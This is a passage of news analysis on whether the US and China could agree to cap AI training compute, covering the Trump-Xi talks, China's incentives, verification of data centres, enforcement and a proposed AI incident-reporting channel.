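Neither the US nor China has publicly proposed a limit on compute. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). They promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

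China has good reasons to want a cap. Its developers are short of chips, and a worldwide cap at the level of the largest American training run would leave a company like Moonshot years of room to grow while holding back OpenAI and Google. Xi also has reason to fear systems that nobody controls. He told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

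But a limit would also have drawbacks for China. McGuire pointed out that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and it has little reason to stop a race it expects to win. A developer-specific cap would keep Chinese companies far behind, and a limit on chips would hurt Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers just as they are trying to replace Nvidia. Inspectors would also need to see inside data centres that both governments would rather keep secret.

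Chinese officials may also doubt American motives. In his September essay, Amodei wrote openly of slowing China's progress and preserving the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Beijing would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for a limit on training. But chips that run models for customers can also train them, so American hawks would see this trade as giving up their best advantage for a promise.

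If the leaders reached an agreement, China could impose it on its companies through the regulators that already oversee its chatbots. Trump could sign it without the Senate's approval, as presidents often do with less important international agreements. He would then need either a law requiring American developers to comply or enough pressure to make them comply without one.

The incident channel has a similar gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need its own rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A joint cap would also need reports of every large training run and a way for each government to check the other's reports.
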